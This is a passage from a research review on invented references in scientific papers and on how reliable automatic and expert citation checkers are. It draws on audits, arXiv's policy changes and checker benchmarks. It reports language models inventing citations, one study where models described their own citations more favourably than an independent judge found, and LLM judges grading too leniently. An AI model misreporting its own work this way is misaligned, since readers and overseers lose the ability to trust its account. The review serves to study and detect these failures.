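If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the estimate is apparently scaled up from the 10% sample.

SSRN's high rate is hard to interpret. If 767 invented references were 1.91% of the total, there were only about 40,000 references in August. That is about a tenth of the monthly average, assuming the SSRN papers cover the same years as the arXiv ones. The August records may have been incomplete, or the rate and the count of 767 may come from different calculations.

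The estimate depends on the assumption that the normal error rate would have stayed level without language models. If authors began to cite more works that databases don't index, the excess would include those real works. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in ordinary mismatches would account for more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central.

There is some evidence that language models caused much of the excess. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts, and subfields with more use had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern.

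### A few inventions in many papers

The average arXiv paper in the study has 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means about one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. These references are spread across many papers, not concentrated among a few authors who let a model write everything. During the study, the share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models give authors a mixture of real and invented references, and that authors accept some of them without checking.

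Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

Many of the names in invented references match no real researcher. Those that do match tend to belong to well-known researchers, who have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This resembles the bias toward famous papers in the closed-book tests.

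The real references in affected papers also favor prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models are changing who gets credit well beyond the invented references, since a model that invented one reference in a paper probably suggested some of the others. They call the evidence suggestive. However, newcomers to a field may cite its best-known researchers even without a model, and for this comparison the study matched papers by date, field and length of reference list, but apparently not by the authors' experience.

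### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. The moderators were evidently rejecting weak papers that also had bad references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, because accepted papers contain the great majority of all references.

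Journals removed few of the invented references that appeared in preprints. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This comparison includes only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it leaves out any paper rejected because reviewers noticed an invented reference.

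Rates of invented references were clearly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and clearly higher in the tenth with the lowest. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

### Audits that check individual references

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines all 17,842 papers from three major language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. The researchers considered only references that mention arXiv or one of these conferences, because good databases exist for both. A program flagged 4,104 references whose titles did not closely match any database record, and the researchers then searched for those works. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such paper, or if the closest real paper differed in at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers.

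Invented references were confirmed in 295 papers. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the rate was 3.7%. All of these papers had been through the conferences' selection process, and 105 of the 154 affected EMNLP papers were in its two main tracks.

The conference figures are minimum estimates, since the researchers ignored references to other journals and conferences. They also stopped checking each paper after confirming one invented reference, so the study can't show what share of all references were invented.

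In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues checked 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on teaching computer science, published between 2021 and April 2026. Programs flagged 464 references as suspicious, and repeated searches by hand narrowed these to 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main conference, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

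Only 13 of the 30 references were entirely made up. The other 17 gave the title of a real paper but listed at least some people who had not written it. One credited a real paper about AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not worked on it. Its conference and DOI were correct, so a reader who followed the link would have found a paper with the right title.

The third audit, *Fabricated citations* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit covered 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. An automated system could check 97.1 million of their references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in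 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Of these papers, 91% had only one or two invented references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references the system checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were invented. The invented references dealt with exactly the right operation, named real urologists and had recent dates.

Invented references appeared in 16.7 of every 10,000 review articles and 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers, a rate 57% higher for reviews. This is the most direct evidence on published literature reviews, but it doesn't show that review authors were more careless, because reviews tend to cite more works and so have more chances to include an invented one. If the reviews in the audit had reference lists 57% longer than those of other papers, the same rate of invention per reference would produce roughly this difference.

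At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Other articles, including systematic reviews, had already cited some of the invented works.

### Why the methods give different numbers

The excess method gives about 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found there in more than three years. The audit covered only the archive's open-access articles, but its rate of invented references is also much lower. It found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checkable references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, roughly one twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate.

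Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, a limitation listed by Practical Neurology. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried a wrong one, such as another paper's.

Case-by-case checking also requires more proof. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invention in only 10% of the papers that their program had flagged, and Denny and colleagues rejected 434 of their 464 suspicious references. Researchers who check individual papers have good reason to be this strict, because a mistake would falsely accuse a paper's authors. The excess method involves no individual accusations, so it can include inventions that no one could prove individually. However, any unrelated change in citation habits or database coverage also affects its result.

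The *Lancet* audit measured its precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged as invented may not be invented. It did not measure how many invented references it missed.

Both approaches can miss references that combine a real title with false authors. The excess method accepts any reference whose title exists, so it would have accepted all 17 such references in the computing education study, more than half of the invented references found there. It also accepts an invented title once several papers cite it, and Google Scholar lists a growing number of works known only from other papers' reference lists. The true number of invented references could be higher than even the excess method suggests.

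The choice between counting papers and counting references also matters:

| Literature | Period | How inventions were found | Affected papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical articles | 2025 | Automatic check of references with identifiers | 0.22% |
| Biomedical articles | Early 2026 | Automatic check of references with identifiers | 0.36% |
| Language-processing conferences | 2024 | Database search, then checks by hand | 0.28% |
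| Language-processing conferences | 2025 | Database search, then checks by hand | 2.59% |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 2026 | Database search, then checks by hand | 2.3% |

These rates are not comparable across fields because the audits excluded different kinds of references. The rise within each audit is more reliable because each team used one method throughout.

### Which tool produced the reference

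An invented reference in a published paper could come from a model writing from memory, a search product that garbled a source, or a person. The *Lancet* audit also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. For instance, 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 had the same two authors and contained 15 invented references in total.

AI tools can invent references even when asked only to format real ones. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese report on such retractions, describes a commentary on the aging brain that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the results. Most of the references were missing from public databases. If the identifiers were correct, Copilot had replaced real papers with invented ones. In another case, the *Journal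 of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose author had used generative AI to find and understand sources. Readers could not have told from the two reference lists which paper's AI tool had been asked to find sources and which had been asked only to format them.

Other authors may copy an invented reference without using AI. Sakai and colleagues point out that Google Scholar and reference-management software can pass on false entries, and they argue against punishing authors based on an invented reference alone.

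The timing of the rise is also ambiguous. In all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of products that search the web and generate citations automatically. The *Lancet* audit instead points to the time journals take to publish. That could explain the delay in PubMed Central, but not among preprints, which appear within days of submission. Authors may also have first used models to polish their English and only later to find literature.

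In a test of 100 references, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that specialized search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent any. This suggests that general chatbots are a more likely source of the invented references in published papers, but none of the audits recorded which product an author had used.

The rates also don't measure how heavily authors rely on models. Suppose that models invent 20% of the references they supply. If authors never checked them, arXiv's rate of 0.39% would mean that models had supplied about 2% of all references. If authors caught nine out of ten inventions, it would mean about 20%. A rate can rise even when the tools are improving. If models invented references half as often but supplied four times as many, the number of inventions would double.

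None of these audits measures whether real references support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues expect misused real references to be more common than invented ones. This is plausible, since about 17% of quotations in medical papers written by people misreport their source.

The audits' data also end at dates between August 2025 and April 2026. They are too old to test whether hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", as the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in November 2026.

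### arXiv's new rules

arXiv restricted literature reviews before it announced penalties for invented references. In October 2025, its notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv was reacting to a flood of such papers, many of them generated with AI, and would probably reject any that came without proof of acceptance.

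The rule should reduce the number of reviews that moderators have to read, but it leaves journals and conferences to check the references. In the bioRxiv comparison, journals left 85.3% of the invented references in place, and the conference papers that contained invented references had already passed peer review.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with clear proof that they did not check a model's output (404 Media). Examples of such proof include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to insert the actual results (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv finds suspicious papers through a detection program and reader complaints.

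Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The audits support that doubt. Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, and most of the references that software flags are real, so a fair ban requires someone to investigate each case.

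Moderators have less and less time for that. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which led to nearly 9,000 support requests. On October 1, arXiv began limiting how often any author can submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

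## How far automatic and human checking can be trusted

Moderators with little time need software to pick out suspicious references, and so do editors and readers of automatic reviews. A checker can pass bad references or claims and flag good ones, and both errors become more common as the question gets harder. Checking whether a paper exists is easier than checking whether it supports a claim, and judging a claim about a whole literature is harder still.

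### Whether the reference exists

An existence checker compares each reference with the closest record it can find in databases or on the web. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool and seven others on two sets of references. For the first set, they altered 2,500 references, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author, and mixed them with 3,586 genuine ones. The second set contains 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. In both sets, a reference to a real paper counts as fake if it gives the wrong authors or journal.

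| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: genuine references flagged | Real manuscripts: fakes caught | Real manuscripts: genuine references flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

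GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references in the first set but almost half of those in the second, probably because references in real manuscripts are messier. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of fakes in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their altered references are realistic. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of those in the first set and 47% in the second. Testing a checker on clean references can therefore greatly understate how often it will flag genuine references in real manuscripts.

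Even CiteAudit's 5.2% false-positive rate would produce many false alarms at scale. An estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were invented. At that rate, the tool would catch 37 of the 39 fakes among 10,000 references but also flag about 514 genuine ones, so only one flag in 15 would be right. The true share of correct flags should be somewhat higher, because the tool also looks for wrong details in references to real papers, and these errors are more common than invented references.

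One way to reduce false accusations is to let the checker leave a case open. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a tool that sorts references into real, hallucinated and "potential". The last group includes references that give an author's nickname or a page range that no database records. In a test with 271 such references, GPT-5.5 called 174 hallucinated, while CiteTracer classified all 271 correctly. CiteTracer's lead is unsurprising, since the same researchers defined the groups and built the tool.

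Li and colleagues ran CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references that conference organizers had found in rejected submissions. It flagged 97.1% and reached no verdict on the rest. This test contained no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. CiteTracer's errors on genuine references, measured in a separate test, are more informative. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of them as hallucinated when it received the bibliographic data in a structured file, and 6.8% when it had to extract the data from a PDF.

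A valid link doesn't prove that a reference is real, because an invented title can carry a real paper's identifier. The tool in Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues' *CiteCheck* (2026) therefore rechecks a reference when its identifier leads to a paper with a different title. It sorted physics references into correct, slightly wrong and fabricated with 88.9% accuracy, 5.7 percentage points better than the best general-purpose model. A person still has to judge the doubtful cases, and many remained unclear when Zhao, Tang and Qian checked such references by hand in their closed-book tests.

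### Whether the source supports the claim

Researchers usually make this judgment with an entailment model or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's text). The substitution experiments showed that entailment models can miss a changed number. LLM judges can handle longer and more technical passages, but their judgments often differ from those of specialists.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) compared a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash with five specialists, nearly all of them computer scientists. For each report, the specialists picked five to eight central claims and read the evidence behind them. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient.

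Scores from such a judge are therefore probably too high. If the 85% applies to full support, the judge's rate of fully supported claims was about 22 percentage points higher than the specialists' (0.31 × 0.85 − 0.31 × 0.15).

A judge can still be useful for ranking systems, because some of its errors average out over many reports. When the specialists ranked whole reports by preference, the judge's scores correlated at 0.40 with their rankings of systems but only 0.25 with their rankings of individual reports. The specialists' preferences matched each other in only 55% of cases, and the judge matched them in 52%.

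Splitting a sentence into separate claims seems an obvious improvement, because a checker may accept a whole sentence when the source supports only part of it. For example, a checker may accept that trees cool a street by day but not at night when the source supports only the claim about daytime. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this kind of mistake repeatedly in its error analysis.

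But splitting a sentence creates more chances for error. If a checker correctly accepts each supported part 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported sentence with four parts only 81% of the time. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, while the cost rose two to four times. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence and the checker judged the parts reliably. Otherwise, it made no difference or made the results worse.

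Like systems that write reviews, checkers can work from abstracts, which leave out details, or from full texts, where details are harder to find. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested scientific claims in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* and got better results from facts extracted from papers than from either abstracts or full texts.

### How accurate specialists are

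Human judgment is the usual standard for testing these checkers, but specialists also miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions, received a report on each from a deep research system, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

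The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those the specialists checked. Of these, 23 were accurate and 120 contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), while someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 accurate claims they judged correctly.

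They were much more accurate when they could review an AI verifier's verdict and reasons. Over three rounds with increasingly strong verifiers, their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

The published percentages allow a closer look at what was apparently the first round:

| Specialist's first answer | Verifier's answer | Claims | Specialist right after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
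| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones. The method reopens a claim only when the verifier disagrees with the current answer, so it misses errors that both share, as the last row shows. The study had no group that rechecked its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may come simply from taking a second look.

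Huang and colleagues then tested automatic verifiers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. The verifiers could search beyond a report's citations, because a cited source may be outdated or unrepresentative.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Accepted claims that are supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
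| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

SAFE, which relies on short search extracts, rejected most of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted nearly everything. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, generates detailed questions about each document it finds. With GPT-4.1, it rejected 12% of supported claims, and its scores imply that it caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones.

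The benchmark may favor DeepFact-Eval, however, because the specialists revised the benchmark's labels while reviewing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. On SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels. The researchers raised this estimate to 94.7% after examining the disagreements, but they did not look for cases where the verdict and the label were both wrong.

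Not counting the planted errors, 27% of the claims had no support. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers selected important and risky claims.

### What the error rates mean for one review

Suppose an automatic review makes 200 claims, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones, which is close to DeepFact-Eval's performance.

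| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Fewer than a third of the flags are correct, so an editor who deleted every flagged claim would remove 19 good claims along with 8 bad ones. The checker is still valuable if someone reads the flagged claims. Experts spent over 400 hours on 944 claims to build the DeepFact benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that pace, checking all 200 claims would take about 85 hours, and checking only the 27 flagged ones would take about 11. Two errors would remain even if the reader recognized all eight flagged errors, and specialists working without help would probably miss some of those eight.

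The result depends heavily on how many of the review's claims are wrong. If 27% were wrong, the same checker would flag about 43 wrong claims and 15 right ones, so most of its flags would be correct. However, about 11 wrong claims would go unflagged, and a reader who relied on the unflagged claims would be misled more often than in the better review.

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the reader examines every claim that either checker flags. If their mistakes are independent, the number of missed errors falls from 2 to 0.4 on average, but false alarms rise from 19 to about 36.

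### Judges that resemble the writer

When one language model judges another's writing, the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. If that text often repeats a misconception, the model writing the review may state it and the judge may rate it as plausible. The judge may also fill in from memory something the source leaves out, then mark the claim as supported by the source.

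A model's own account of its citations can also be too favorable. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues asked models to state the purpose of each citation they wrote. Claude described 75% of its citations as supporting the cited work. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found supportive wording in only 20% to 41% of the sentences, depending on which model had written them. This compares a stated purpose with a reading of the finished sentence, so it doesn't show how much shared training data matters.

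New evidence can make up for some of the similarity between models. In the *DeepFact* experiments, AI verifiers also reviewed one another's verdicts, and review always raised the original verifier's accuracy. Two of the verifiers ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but searched in different ways. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limited the reviews more than the reviewer's skill did. Giving a judge its own search may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

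### Systems that check while writing

A system could also check each citation before it enters the text. *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *DeepFact*'s) presents such a system, built from three small language models. The first marks where a paragraph needs citations. The second works out what each citation is for and writes search terms. The third searches Semantic Scholar and compares the results with the claim. If no paper fits, it changes the search terms and tries again.

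The researchers removed the citations from 200 paragraphs of computer science papers and tested whether ReCite could restore them. The scores below combine precision and recall. The strict score counts a citation as correct only if it is the original paper in the right place. The lenient score also counts substitutes rated appropriate by an LLM judge.

| System | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
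| ReCite | 39.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 36.6% |
| Claude Code, running on another company's model | 21.5% | 25.9% |

ReCite cannot invent a paper, but it often chose one that neither the original authors nor the judge would have accepted. Like reference recall, the strict score gives no credit for a different but equally suitable paper. The lenient score can give credit to a paper whose main text does not support the claim, because ReCite and its judge are given only bibliographic details and abstracts.

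Training the model that checks candidate papers contributed little. When the researchers replaced that model with an untrained version, the strict score fell by 1.1 points and the lenient score by 4.3. Replacing the model that writes search terms with an untrained version lowered the scores by 21.7 and 16.3 points. This suggests that finding good candidates was the larger problem. Checking may still be important, since the untrained model could still compare papers with claims.

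*Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies checks at every stage of writing a complete review. The system searches for literature before settling each level of the outline, takes extracts from full papers, and returns to those papers up to four times while revising. In reviews of 8,000 tokens, it reached a citation recall of 98.2% and a precision of 89.3%, compared with 87.1% and 76.7% for GPT-5.2 with an academic search tool.

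GPT-4o judged these scores. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported statements, even a perfect review would score only about 90%, so a score of 98% means that GPT-4o rejected very few statements. It may have been right to accept the rest, but the specialists' experience with the Gemini judge is a reason for caution.

Using a checker during writing also makes it less informative afterwards. In the review with 200 claims, suppose the writer correctly repairs every bad claim the checker flags and rewrites the 19 good claims it flags by mistake until they pass. A second run of the same checker would then find no errors, although the two it originally missed would still be there. Measuring the remaining errors requires a different judge or a person.

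### Claims about a whole literature

Some of the most important sentences in a review describe many papers, so no single source can confirm them. Ai and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with 718 claims on which expert-maintained databases record a settled view, such as whether one protein activates another. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers matched two of the databases.

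| What the model used | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 63% | 53% |
| Five retrieved abstracts | 66% | 48% |
| Repeated searches | 78% | 70% |
| Repeated searches with a separate record of the evidence | 80% | 78% |

On average, the model did no better with five retrieved abstracts than from memory. It did somewhat better with a single abstract chosen by experts, where agreement across the two databases was 60.3%, compared with 52.2% for the five retrieved ones. In both cases, it tended to treat missing support as evidence against the claim. Searching repeatedly helped a great deal, but about one answer in five still didn't match the databases. Ai and colleagues used short factual claims that curators had already settled, which should be easier to check than the sentences in a typical review.

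A claim that "most studies find" an effect requires a complete set of studies and a consistent way to count them. Even a correct count can mislead. If watering street trees does cool a street, but each trial has only a 40% chance of detecting the effect, about six trials in ten will report no clear result.

A search that finds nothing cannot prove that "no study has tested" a question, though a single paper can disprove it. If a search has an independent 70% chance of finding each relevant study, it will miss all of them only 3% of the time when three exist, but 30% of the time when only one does. The claim is therefore least reliable in the thinly studied areas where reviewers are most likely to make it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems reported any method for checking whether an idea was new.

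Four papers may appear to agree when two of them report the same trial and the other two are later reviews that repeat its result. Each citation would pass a check of whether the paper supports the statement, but the four papers would provide only one piece of evidence. A checker has to trace each statement to its original data before counting it as separate evidence.

To check a comparison between two papers, the checker needs the measurement conditions from both. Suppose one paper reports that trees cool the air by 2 °C and another that reflective roofs cool it by 0.5 °C. The sentence "trees cool better than roofs" matches these numbers, but the comparison is unfair if the first paper measured shade at midday and the second averaged a whole day.

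### How omission can mislead

The following paragraph is invented:

> In trials, watering street trees lowered the afternoon temperature by 0.8 °C in a desert city (A), 0.6 °C in a coastal city (B) and 0.7 °C in a mountain city (C). These trials show that watering street trees cools the air by about 0.7 °C (A, B, C).

All three papers exist and report these numbers, and the last sentence follows from them. The paragraph would get full marks for existence and citation recall. Its provenance could be sound too, since the model may have taken every number from the papers instead of its memory.

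Suppose that five other trials, equally large and well designed, found changes between −0.1 and 0.1 °C, with an average of zero. The average reduction across all eight trials is then 2.1 ÷ 8, or about 0.26 °C. The paragraph's estimate is nearly three times that, and most of the trials found almost no cooling. A specialist could read papers A, B and C in full without noticing the problem, because the contrary evidence is in papers that the review doesn't cite.

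### How to test for missing evidence

An independent search is the most direct test. Someone who has not seen the review's references searches for trials on the same question and compares the two lists. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many trials exist:

estimated total = trials in the first list × trials in the second list ÷ trials in both

Suppose the second search finds six trials, including two of the three in the review. The estimated total is 3 × 6 ÷ 2, or nine. Together the lists contain seven different trials, so about two are probably still missing, though only one actually is. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both use the same database and similar search terms, they will tend to find the same trials and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

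In a registered protocol, reviewers publish their question, databases, search terms and rules for including studies before they search. If the rules would have admitted the five missing trials, a reader can ask why the review left them out. The protocol also makes it harder for reviewers to change the rules after seeing the results. But it doesn't guarantee that the search terms were good, and an AI tool that returns different papers for the same request may not be able to repeat the search its protocol describes.

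When experts have already completed a systematic review, researchers can compare an automatic conclusion with the experts' conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this with Cochrane reviews, which assess the evidence on medical questions. An LLM judge checks whether each fact in the AI's conclusion agrees with the abstract and plain-language summary of the Cochrane review. It also measures recall by checking whether the AI's conclusion contains the facts it should. A similar comparison would reveal the problem in the paragraph about watering trees, because its figure of 0.7 °C would conflict with an expert average of 0.26 °C.

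Like key-point recall, this test does not depend on which papers a system cites. But it relies on an expert review, which may be mistaken or which the system may copy. The comparison is impossible if nobody has systematically reviewed the topic. Of the three methods, only an independent search can then find the missing trials.
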